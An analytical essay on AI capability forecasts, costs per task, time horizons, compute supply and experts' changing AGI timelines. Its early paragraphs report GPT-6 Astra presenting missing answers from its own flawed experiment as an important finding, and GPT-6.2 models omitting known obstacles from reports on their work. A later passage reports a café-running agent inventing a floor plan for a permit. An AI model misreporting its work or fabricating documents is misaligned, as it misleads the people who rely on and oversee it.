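Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

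None of the work was good enough to accept without changes. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and put in so much information that the chart was hard to read. The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt.

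*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two next-generation models in its title, which by then had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This shows a gap between benchmarks and work for the most expensive models, but not whether the gap is wider for cheap ones. The tasks also came from one small research institute and may not represent other workplaces.

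Results on paid freelance projects are similar and show clear progress. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Opus 4.8, from the model line below Fable, met it on 8.3%. The newer models also used better supporting software, so the increase does not measure improvement in the models alone.

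GPT-6.2 shows another way good scores can fail to carry over. Thezvi collected mostly negative reactions to Astra from users, who found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with". According to the system card, both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Kan and colleagues blame very heavy RL training combined with poor examples for the model to imitate. That is an outside guess, but it would fit Ord's suspicion that RL produces strong gains on the tasks a developer chooses and weaker gains elsewhere.

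The price per task excludes the time people spend checking results and repairing failures like these. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2.54 less per task than GPT-6 Astra, but if a failed task takes $50 of someone's time to fix, the saving disappears once Sol fails about 5 percentage points more often than Astra. When software can check the work automatically, as in many programming tasks, a failure may only require another attempt, so the cheaper model can fail much more often and still be the better choice.

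## Extrapolating capability trends when costs per task change

Forecasts of AI capabilities often extrapolate from past scores. This works only if whatever raised the scores can continue, and it is useful in practice only if someone can afford the predicted capabilities. Both conditions depend on how much of the recent progress came from spending more on each task.

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If that pace continued, the record would rise 42 points in three years, from GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September 2026 to 208 in September 2029. At the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, it would rise 18 points, to 184. For comparison, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, which is 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). The three-year gain would therefore be slightly more than twice that gap at the faster rate and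 slightly less than the gap at the slower one.

### A one-time gain or a lasting faster rate

Developers may have made a one-time gain by learning to train models that use a long chain of thought well, after which progress will return to its earlier pace. Or RL training and longer reasoning may keep producing gains faster than the older methods did.

Epoch AI's fitted trend lines show an immediate jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. That initial lead of about 5 points has grown by about 8 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, but the record would have reached only about 148 by then if the lead had stayed at its initial size.

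However, a one-time gain can be spread over several years, and during that time the results look the same as a permanently faster rate. Ord expected developers to run out of cheap increases in RL training after about one more tenfold step. Answers also can't keep getting ten times longer without becoming too expensive. If the extra 8 points a year ran out after one more year, the next three years would bring 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 points, which is closer to the 18 points at the slower rate than to the 42 at the faster one.

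Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. One measure was the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The team repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, the best fit was two separate lines, with a jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep.

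Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the test can't determine the current rate precisely. It also could not have detected a temporary boost, because none of the eight curves speeds up and then slows down.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on this kind of task. A change would also be hard to detect, because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A rate of 14 points a year may therefore be too high for work that is hard to check.

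The timing is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the index began to rise faster in April 2024, five months before o1, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October. A few record-setting models are not enough to date a change to the month, but the April estimate allows for causes other than reasoning. That analysis also estimated the earlier pace at about 8 points a year instead of 6, partly because it included models from before 2023, whose scores are very uncertain. At 8 points a year, the slow path would add 24 points in three years.

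### Why the non-reasoning line is a poor comparison

The difference between 42 and 18 points may include gains that didn't come from reasoning. The slower line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, even though some don't write a long chain of thought. One of these is Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, which scored 140.6, almost 3 points above the slower line extended to that date.

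The larger problem is that laboratories moved money, chips and researchers to reasoning models. Without reasoning models, they would have spent those resources on something else, such as larger networks or better training text, and might have gained more than 6 points a year. The line could also be too high for a world without reasoning models, because developers can now train ordinary models on text that reasoning models wrote.

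Comparing two versions of one network avoids part of this problem. In July 2025, Alibaba released its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in an ordinary version, which scores 139.0, and a thinking version, which scores 144.8. The difference of almost 6 points is close to reasoning models' initial lead. By that month, the two trend lines were about 11 points apart, so if Qwen3 is typical, reasoning on a fixed network accounts for about half of that gap. The rest would have come from better or larger networks and from better reasoning training than Alibaba's.

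### What three years do to costs

The yearly rates of cost change come from Gundlach and colleagues' price data for 2024 and 2025. The table compounds these rates over three years, starting from GPT-6 Astra's cost of $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index.

| | Yearly change | Change after three years | A task that costs $3.26 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching today's level of ability | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 125 to 1,000 times cheaper | 2.6 cents to 0.3 cents |
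| Running the record holder | 3 to 18 times more expensive | 27 to 5,832 times more expensive | $88 to about $19,000 |

Neither range is a forecast. If the cost of today's ability fell by 40% a year, the rate Zhu measured, the $3.26 task would still cost 70 cents after three years, only 4.6 times less. The 18-fold rise almost certainly can't last, since few customers would pay $19,000 for a task like those in the index. Either the cost of setting records will rise more slowly, or the money will be spent on work that is worth far more.

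The cost of the record holder matters most for the date when an AI system first does something. A laboratory or a government can pay for one very expensive run to prove a theorem or find a weakness in software, even if nobody else could afford to repeat it. Wide use depends on how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. If the first successful run costs X times what ordinary users would pay, and the price falls by a factor of r each year, they have to wait

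ln(X) / ln(r) years

When the first run costs ten times too much for wide use, the wait is one year if prices fall tenfold per year, 17 months if they fall fivefold, and four and a half years at Zhu's rate. A forecast of wide use based only on record scores leaves out this delay, whose length depends on a rate that researchers still dispute.

### Do longer tasks cost too much?

METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, are among the most widely extrapolated results in AI. METR's headline figures show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost, so a longer horizon could partly reflect higher spending per task.

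In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. If horizons and the cost of a task at the horizon both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same and AI remains as competitive with human labour as before. If the cost of a task grows faster than the horizon, the newest abilities become less competitive.

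METR published a chart of the horizon each model reached at different spending limits. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across it. For each model, he looked for the point with the lowest hourly cost and a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

The lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near a model's limits. Grok 4 cost $13 per hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which a model fails half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost per task rose roughly 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the task length less than tripled.

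Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that METR's trend is partly due to spending on inference and that practical use will lag increasingly behind it. He cautioned that the chart covers few models and that he did not plot costs against release dates. He also noted that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an expensive older model. Those estimates might be several times too high, and the apparent rise depends heavily on them.

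### Rising cost or larger tasks

Ryan Greenblatt objects to this kind of conclusion in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so rising AI costs are a problem only if they rise as a share of what a person would charge for the same task.

Suppose an engineer costs $120 per hour and a model completes one-hour tasks for $3, which is 2.5% of the human cost. If its successor completes eight-hour tasks for $24, the share is still 2.5%, so developers could repeat that step many times. If the successor instead costs $480 for an eight-hour task, the share rises twentyfold to 50%, and another twentyfold rise would make the model ten times as expensive as the engineer. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second kind of gain, in which the model's cost rises relative to the human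 cost.

He pictures this as a frontier on a chart, with the budget for a task on one axis and the longest task a worker can complete for that budget on the other. For people, the line is straight, because twice the money buys twice the work. For an AI model, the line starts parallel to the human one at a much lower cost, but it flattens beyond a certain task length, where extra spending adds less and less to the length of task the model can complete.

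A better model may do the same tasks for less money, which moves the frontier towards lower budgets. It may also stay on the straight part of the frontier for longer, and so complete larger tasks at the same low share of human cost. A release relies on inference scaling if the straight part stays where it was and the model only makes better use of very large budgets.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 extended the straight part. He allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost. His charts use invented data to illustrate what he expects, so they are not evidence for it.

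Inference scaling in his sense can't continue for long before the AI costs as much as a human. In his example of a task with easily checked answers, eight times as much computation doubles the time horizon. Each doubling then multiplies the AI's cost relative to a human's by four. A model that starts at 1% of the human cost would reach 100% by the time its horizon had grown tenfold. If the horizon doubled every seven months, that would take less than two years.

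### Measured costs on METR's tasks

One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that the question should be easy to check by comparing how fast costs and horizons double. METR has published how many tokens each run used and what a person would cost for each task. For each model, a later analysis took the successful runs on tasks close to that model's 50% horizon, multiplied the tokens used by market prices, and divided by the human cost.

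For the newest models in the data, the median run cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Spending limits also made little difference to the growth rate. From 2024 on, the horizon doubled about every three months without a limit, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months when a model could spend at most 1/32 of the human cost.

The analysis also found a flaw in Ord's method. The spending limits in METR's chart apply to every task, including tasks much longer than the horizon, and success on those longer tasks raises the estimated horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit high enough for tasks of four hours or more, but Ord divided that limit by a horizon of less than two hours. The median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range required a limit of more than $10. Across models,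 this kind of calculation overstated the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, and errors that vary so much can easily create or hide a trend.

The measured costs also have problems. Models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the cost of successful runs understates the cost of typical work. Counting failed runs raised the share noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but not for most other models. METR also used different control software for different models. The data include only total token counts, so the analysis uses the average of the input and output prices for every token. Agents mostly read cached input, which is cheaper, so the true costs may be even lower.

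These errors could hide a rising trend only if they grew from one model to the next, and there is no sign that they did. Greenblatt's account therefore fits the results on METR's tasks better than Ord's does. If a customer can recognise failures and try again, two attempts at 3% of the human price each still cost only 6%.

The result may not extend to other kinds of work. GPQA-Diamond and AIME questions do not get longer from year to year, yet the cost of the record run on such benchmarks rose at least threefold annually, so it must have risen as a share of what a human expert would charge. That share started out tiny, which let developers increase it many times before the cost became prohibitive. Some of the gains on fixed benchmarks therefore came from spending that can't grow indefinitely, while the gains in task length apparently did not need a rising share.

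### Whether there are enough chips

Even if AI stays at 3% of human cost, the cost of each task at the horizon grows as fast as the horizon, about 3.3-fold per year if the horizon doubles every seven months and 16-fold if it doubles every three. Customers may be glad to pay, but providers would still have to supply the computing.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran the open model Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The estimate falls as the input in each request gets longer. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 input tokens, a typical figure for programming agents, they could produce 6 billion. With 128,000, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth of the first figure.

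Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold per year for a model of fixed size, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process had been growing about tenfold. Epoch AI estimated demand from the heaviest users by applying reported use at Apple and Meta to every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily, which gave between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

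At 25,000 input tokens per request, supply is 30 times the lower estimate of demand and 1.5 times the higher one. If demand grows tenfold per year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up in about three years under the lower estimate and within five months under the higher one. At 128,000 input tokens, the higher estimate is already eight times supply. Agents that work through long records will therefore face a shortage well before people who ask short questions.

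Epoch AI more recently measured 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity. At that rate, capacity would grow 97-fold over three years, compared with 39-fold at the earlier rate and 18-fold at the 2.6-fold yearly rate of raw computing. If demand grew tenfold each year, it would rise 1,000-fold over the same period, so faster growth in capacity would postpone a shortage but not prevent it.

Demand for computing may not grow tenfold when token use does. Much of the growth in tokens could come from small models, and price cuts have encouraged people to use more tokens. Better methods also let smaller models replace large ones, which reduces the computing needed for existing uses and makes new uses affordable.

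If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and most people to move to smaller models that soon match today's best. Anthropic has already reduced usage limits at busy times. A price rise caused by such a shortage would be weak evidence that algorithms had stopped improving.

The leading laboratories can exceed the limit for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's spending on computing is rising at the same rate. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If both rates continued, a company that started with a tenth of the total would need all of it in about five years. Even the largest companies' growth must eventually slow to that of the whole industry.

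### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what such a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. The model assumes that the supply of experimental compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, determines how fast algorithms improve. After a short adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

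Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, and a 1% increase in A × C lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues can use the ratio between those rates to get the whole factor in front of g, without estimating γ, λ or β separately. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Going from a two-hour task to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes 6.4 doublings, or 3.7 years at the old pace and 7.5 years at the new one.

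The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at a similar rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can complete at 80% reliability are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in task length must happen after the slowdown.

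Whitfill's team tested one part of the model within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after also adjusting for overtraining. The horizon levelled off slightly for the largest models. Most of the horizons were calculated from other benchmark scores, not measured directly.

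Neither family consists of reasoning models, and the theory has no term for inference compute. This matters because METR's trend sped up in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If compute growth did not also speed up, the horizon was not simply proportional to compute. A one-time gain from reasoning would also inflate the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, making both the trend forecast and the slowdown forecast too optimistic. But the forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since grown faster. The projected dates are therefore less useful than the relationship between compute growth and delay.

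The assumption about research matters even more. If AI systems could improve algorithms without additional chips, progress could continue or accelerate even if compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility, which forecasters call a software-only singularity, and say their model would stop applying once it began.

### If one source of progress stalls

Some of the earlier evidence can be used to roughly estimate the size of each kind of stall. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of a run constant, the yearly gain fell by about half on GPQA-Diamond and by about 15% on AIME. If the same proportions applied to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record would rise 7 to 12 points a year at constant spending per task, or 22 to 36 points in three years instead of 42. The conversion is not arbitrary, because both calculations use the logarithm of the odds of a correct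 answer, but two benchmarks are limited evidence for an index that combines dozens.

Training scale will probably stall gradually. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of new chips is growing now. That pace can continue only while training runs take a growing share of the supply.

If efficiency stopped improving, today's abilities would still get cheaper as chips improved. At the recent growth rate of 49% per year in chip performance per dollar, their cost would fall 3.3-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold to 1,000-fold in the earlier example.

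The table sets out what should happen to the trend in each case, assuming that the other two sources of progress continue.

| Main source of recent gains | Training compute stops growing | Spending per task stops growing | Efficiency stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Record scores slow sharply, while existing abilities keep getting cheaper | Record scores hardly slow | Record scores keep rising while training budgets grow, but existing abilities get cheaper only as chips improve |
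| More inference per task | Record scores keep rising for as long as customers accept larger bills | Record scores slow sharply, and cheaper tokens provide most of the remaining gains | Each new record costs more, and wide use falls further behind |
| Better methods | Record scores slow little if small experiments are enough to find new methods, and a great deal if research needs ever more compute | Record scores hardly slow, because the same budget buys more each year | Record scores slow sharply, and prices fall only as chips improve |

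## What forecasters have concluded

Forecasters who follow these trends mostly want to know when AI systems will be able to do all AI research and development, because progress might then speed up sharply. Some also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that many experts moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Views about model size and the cost of long reasoning contributed to both changes.

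### GPT-5 and the move to later dates

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives 45% for the start of 2033, down from about 50%. Greenblatt told a reader of the Redwood Research blog that the change did not come mostly from GPT-5. He used the release as an occasion to write up what he had learned during the year.

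At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought that far more RL training and larger training runs might produce models by about August that could complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's time horizon at that success rate was roughly two hours. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but Greenblatt thought much of the improvement could be a one-time gain from o3. He expected them to double every 170 days over the next two years.

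At that pace, models would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt thought going from there to automating all research engineering would probably take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI research would take roughly another 3 to 18 months. His later dates came mainly from the measured speed of progress.

He also took GPT-5's probable size as some evidence that OpenAI expected less from additional pre-training than from additional RL. As he understood it, OpenAI had not built GPT-5 on a substantially better base model.

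That is a claim about relative returns. A company can believe that a larger network would help and still do RL first while RL is cheap, as Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 suggests. One reader of Greenblatt's post proposed that OpenAI wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could. Nesov thought OpenAI did not yet have enough large-memory servers to run a bigger one.

These readings lead to different forecasts. Larger training runs would add little if the returns to pre-training had become weak, but customers could expect a jump in performance once the hardware arrived if OpenAI had only delayed using its compute. GPT-4.5 could not show which reading was right, partly because it was an early step in a much larger expansion of computing power. By one outside estimate, the largest training system of 2024 was about 14 times as fast as that of 2022, and the one planned for 2026 would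 be ten times as fast as the 2024 system.

Events in 2026 have favoured the second reading. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin attributes this to the model's size, and reports industry talk that it has about five times as many parameters as the Opus models before it, though Anthropic has not confirmed a figure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its own large training run, to customers in September 2026, within the period when Nesov had expected the company to have enough large-memory racks for a bigger flagship.

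One jump does not establish a faster trend. Over the next two months, Anthropic developed Mythos Preview into Mythos 5 and progress returned to its earlier rate, even though the company's researchers were by then using Mythos in their work. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies have the chips and memory to train the largest model yet. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers the less favourable possibility that Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusually large factor that it can't keep repeating.

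### Does expensive reasoning delay AGI?

Ord's arguments give a different reason to expect later dates. He argues that users pay for longer reasoning with every task and that cheap increases in RL have nearly run out. On this view, the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 relied on methods where spending started very low and could not keep growing at the same rate for long.

Wiblin made a similar argument to a wide audience in January 2026. He suggested that inference scaling might account for more than half of the capability gains through 2025, and that if the trend continued, AI would eventually cost more than the people it was meant to replace.

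By July, Wiblin had partly withdrawn this conclusion because of Redwood Research's analysis of METR's tasks. In that analysis, the cost of successful AI runs stayed at about 3% of the human cost. Chains of thought had become hundreds or thousands of times longer, but mainly because the tasks were larger. Wiblin no longer expects inference costs to be a significant constraint in the next few years, though he cautions that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

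The 3% figure also means that a company could let a model think about 30 times longer before it cost as much as a person. Wiblin points out that performance would jump once, and progress would then return to its earlier rate. The jump might be small, because both people and models gain less and less from thinking longer about the same problem.

Wiblin's change of mind seems justified for software tasks like METR's, but less so for benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, where the cost of record-setting runs did rise relative to the cost of human work. Even there, high costs would delay widespread use by only a few years if prices keep falling as quickly as Epoch AI expects.

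### How the AI Futures Project counts compute and cost

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a new forecasting model in December 2025. The model combines training compute and better methods into effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods. Effective compute rose about 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

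One of the milestones is an Automated Coder, an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. A critic of the model suggested that such a system might exist in 2031 but be too expensive to use until 2035. One of the model's creators replied that the definition already requires efficiency, so in the critic's example the Automated Coder would arrive in 2035. The 2031 system would count only as a very expensive way of getting the same ability.

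Two forecasters who expect the same events could give dates for AGI four years apart if one dates it by its first demonstration and the other by affordable use. If both believed that recent gains came from inference scaling, this would delay the second forecaster's date much more than the first's.

The same author thought that a large majority of the relevant gains had come from other sources, and would otherwise have assumed slower progress. The author's central assumption was that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. This was slower than the most recent trend and made some allowance for that trend being temporary.

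The argument about inference starts from Ord's exchange rates between effective compute and inference. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would be worth about 100 times more inference if it worked like RL, or a million times more if it worked like pre-training. However, on METR's tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours. GPT-5 might not have been cheaper than GPT-4o on ten-minute tasks, but no affordable amount of extra inference would have let GPT-4o catch up on two-hour tasks.

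So no single exchange rate holds for all tasks, and any such rate fails on the difficult ones that matter most for automating research. This is a good objection to using Ord's ratios in forecasts. But GPT-5 also needed a great many tokens to reach its full horizon, so its gain, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, required both better training and longer answers.

The project's forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. According to a comment on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the new dates fell between their original ones and the later ones they gave at the end of 2025.

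### What changed in 2026

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt also changed direction, almost doubling his probability of full automation by the end of 2028.

| Date of forecast | Full automation of AI research by about the end of 2028 | Longer-range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% | about 50% by the start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | about 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 |
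| March 2026 | just under 30% | 50% by early 2031, for a slightly easier milestone |

The easier milestone is reached when losing all its human researchers would hurt a leading AI company less than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt borrowed this definition from Ajeya Cotra, whose own median is early 2030, about a year earlier than his.

Most of Greenblatt's reasons concern what models could do. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 far exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. Time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, compared with the 170 days he had forecast. Over two years, horizons would grow about 20-fold at his forecast pace and more than 100-fold at the 2025 pace.

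Greenblatt had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years. In these projects, the system could easily check its own work, for example by writing tests and improving the program until it passed. A mistake then wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. He estimated that models had a 50% chance of completing such tasks at lengths between a month and several years of a person's work. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected a gap of only about fourfold.

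This estimate allows the AI to spend roughly as much on tokens and experiments combined as a person would cost. That is about 30 times the typical share of human cost in Redwood Research's analysis of METR's tasks. Some of the horizon's extra length may therefore come from what Greenblatt calls inference scaling, in which AI gets more expensive relative to people. The horizon could be shorter on a much smaller budget.

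His views on cost changed less. He had expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025, partly because he thought some of the 2025 gains came from easy improvements in RL and from models costing more relative to people. In March, he still somewhat believed this but gave it less weight.

He changed his mind more clearly about pre-training. He now expected training compute to increase substantially during 2026, probably mostly for pre-training, with large returns. He thinks models still have poor judgement in many areas, and that judgement improves mainly through pre-training unless developers do RL in that area. Larger base models could therefore help with the work that RL on checkable tasks has improved less.

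Faster growth in time horizons explains only part of the change in Greenblatt's dates. Another commenter on the *Q1 2026 timelines update* extended the latest trend at 80% reliability, a doubling every 125 days, which would have models completing month-long tasks in February 2029. That is only about six months earlier than in Greenblatt's GPT-5 post, but his median for automating research is about two years earlier. Some of the difference is because the milestone is easier. Greenblatt also expects the later steps to go faster, because AI that is more useful to researchers speeds up the next round of research.

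Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had considered such acceleration more likely from the start. In August 2025, he gave about a 35% chance that time horizons would double at least twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day trend before models reached month-long tasks, because each doubling might be easier than the last. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%, but by March 2026 he thought this faster doubling was already happening on software tasks that are easy to check, earlier than he had expected. Neither view depends on whether tokens get cheaper.

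Wiblin brought his dates forward for almost the opposite reasons. METR's time horizons did not change his forecast, because they had kept doubling every four months, as he expected. His lower estimate of inference costs did, as did the earlier arrival of useful AI agents, faster revenue growth, Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research, and the jump with Mythos.

Together, these shortened his forecast by about a year. In January, he had said he would be shocked if AI fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He didn't say how much of this change came from his new view of costs.

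Some forecasters had expected progress to slow by now. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend of 2024 and 2025, argues that capabilities depend less on compute than people believed, because companies can find new methods, such as RL on reasoning, that use only a fraction of their training compute. Its author nevertheless guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such slowdown so far. Its best score rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Time horizons are now a poor test of the prediction, because the best models have reached the top of METR's range of tasks. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible, especially if the gains of 2026 came from unusually large training runs.

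### Reasons to expect a slower path

Wiblin still sees a real chance that full automation will take until the mid-2030s. One reason is that nobody outside the AI labs knows how much RL on checkable tasks helps models with work that lacks quick feedback. If it helps only a little, models could become superhuman programmers and still be mediocre at running a research programme.

The trials Wiblin describes show large gaps. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and found suppliers, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the model managed badly. Wiblin thinks models are getting better at such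 work, but there is no good measure of whether they are catching up with their performance on tidier tasks.

More thinking time would probably not fix these problems. In a simulated vending-machine business, the models' main weakness was that they rarely stopped to consider how to make the most profit. Agents in another project, the AI Village, spent too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans. These examples weaken the case that AGI already exists at a high enough price.

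Another reason is that compute can't keep growing at its present rate. Wiblin expects its growth to slow by about 2030, and Greenblatt expects it to start slowing within about three years. Both therefore expect slower progress if AI has not begun to speed up research substantially by then.

According to Wiblin, the cost of renting an H100, a chip introduced in 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. He attributes this to models becoming useful faster than the supply of chips can grow. Todd notes that compute prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the chip supply, because each chip can then do more valuable work. Better algorithms can therefore make computing more expensive for a while, even though each task needs less of it.

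Others think the evidence does little to rule out short timelines. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, as writing in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Wiblin agrees, but one of his main uncertainties is whether automating AI research would make much difference at first. If computing power limits experiments and training runs, a company could replace its whole staff with AI and perhaps only double its rate of progress.

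### Cheaper models as additional researchers

Models that need less computation affect this feedback directly. If AI systems do part of the research, halving the computation they need lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Tadepalli asks whether such gains could sustain an accelerating cycle without more chips or human researchers. He calls this cycle a software-driven intelligence explosion.

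In his model, technology improves according to

growth of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and δ sets the overall pace. A λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Progress accelerates only if research output grows fast enough to overcome both effects.

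AI contributes to research output through its capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and its efficiency on those tasks. A better result on the same task for the same computation counts as a gain in efficiency. For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return, meaning how many doublings come from one doubling of cumulative research effort. For efficiency, the return is

ln(yearly efficiency factor) / ln(yearly research factor)

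He measures the research factor by the growth in research staff at AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore has to improve more than 2.4-fold a year for its return to exceed 1. If the return is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the next round requires, and growth eventually slows.

His main estimate of efficiency comes from *The Price of Progress*, which found that open-weight prices fell 3.2-fold a year. Because that figure is based on few models and a short period, he combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered his central estimate to 2.5-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The table shows how much the return changes with other estimates of efficiency.

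| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | Open-weight prices after removing hardware gains | 1.36 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's combined estimate | 1.07 |
| 1.7-fold | Open-weight prices if chips improved as fast as Epoch AI's recent measure of agent capacity suggests | 0.62 |
| 1.1-fold | Only those training improvements that do not depend on scale | 0.10 |

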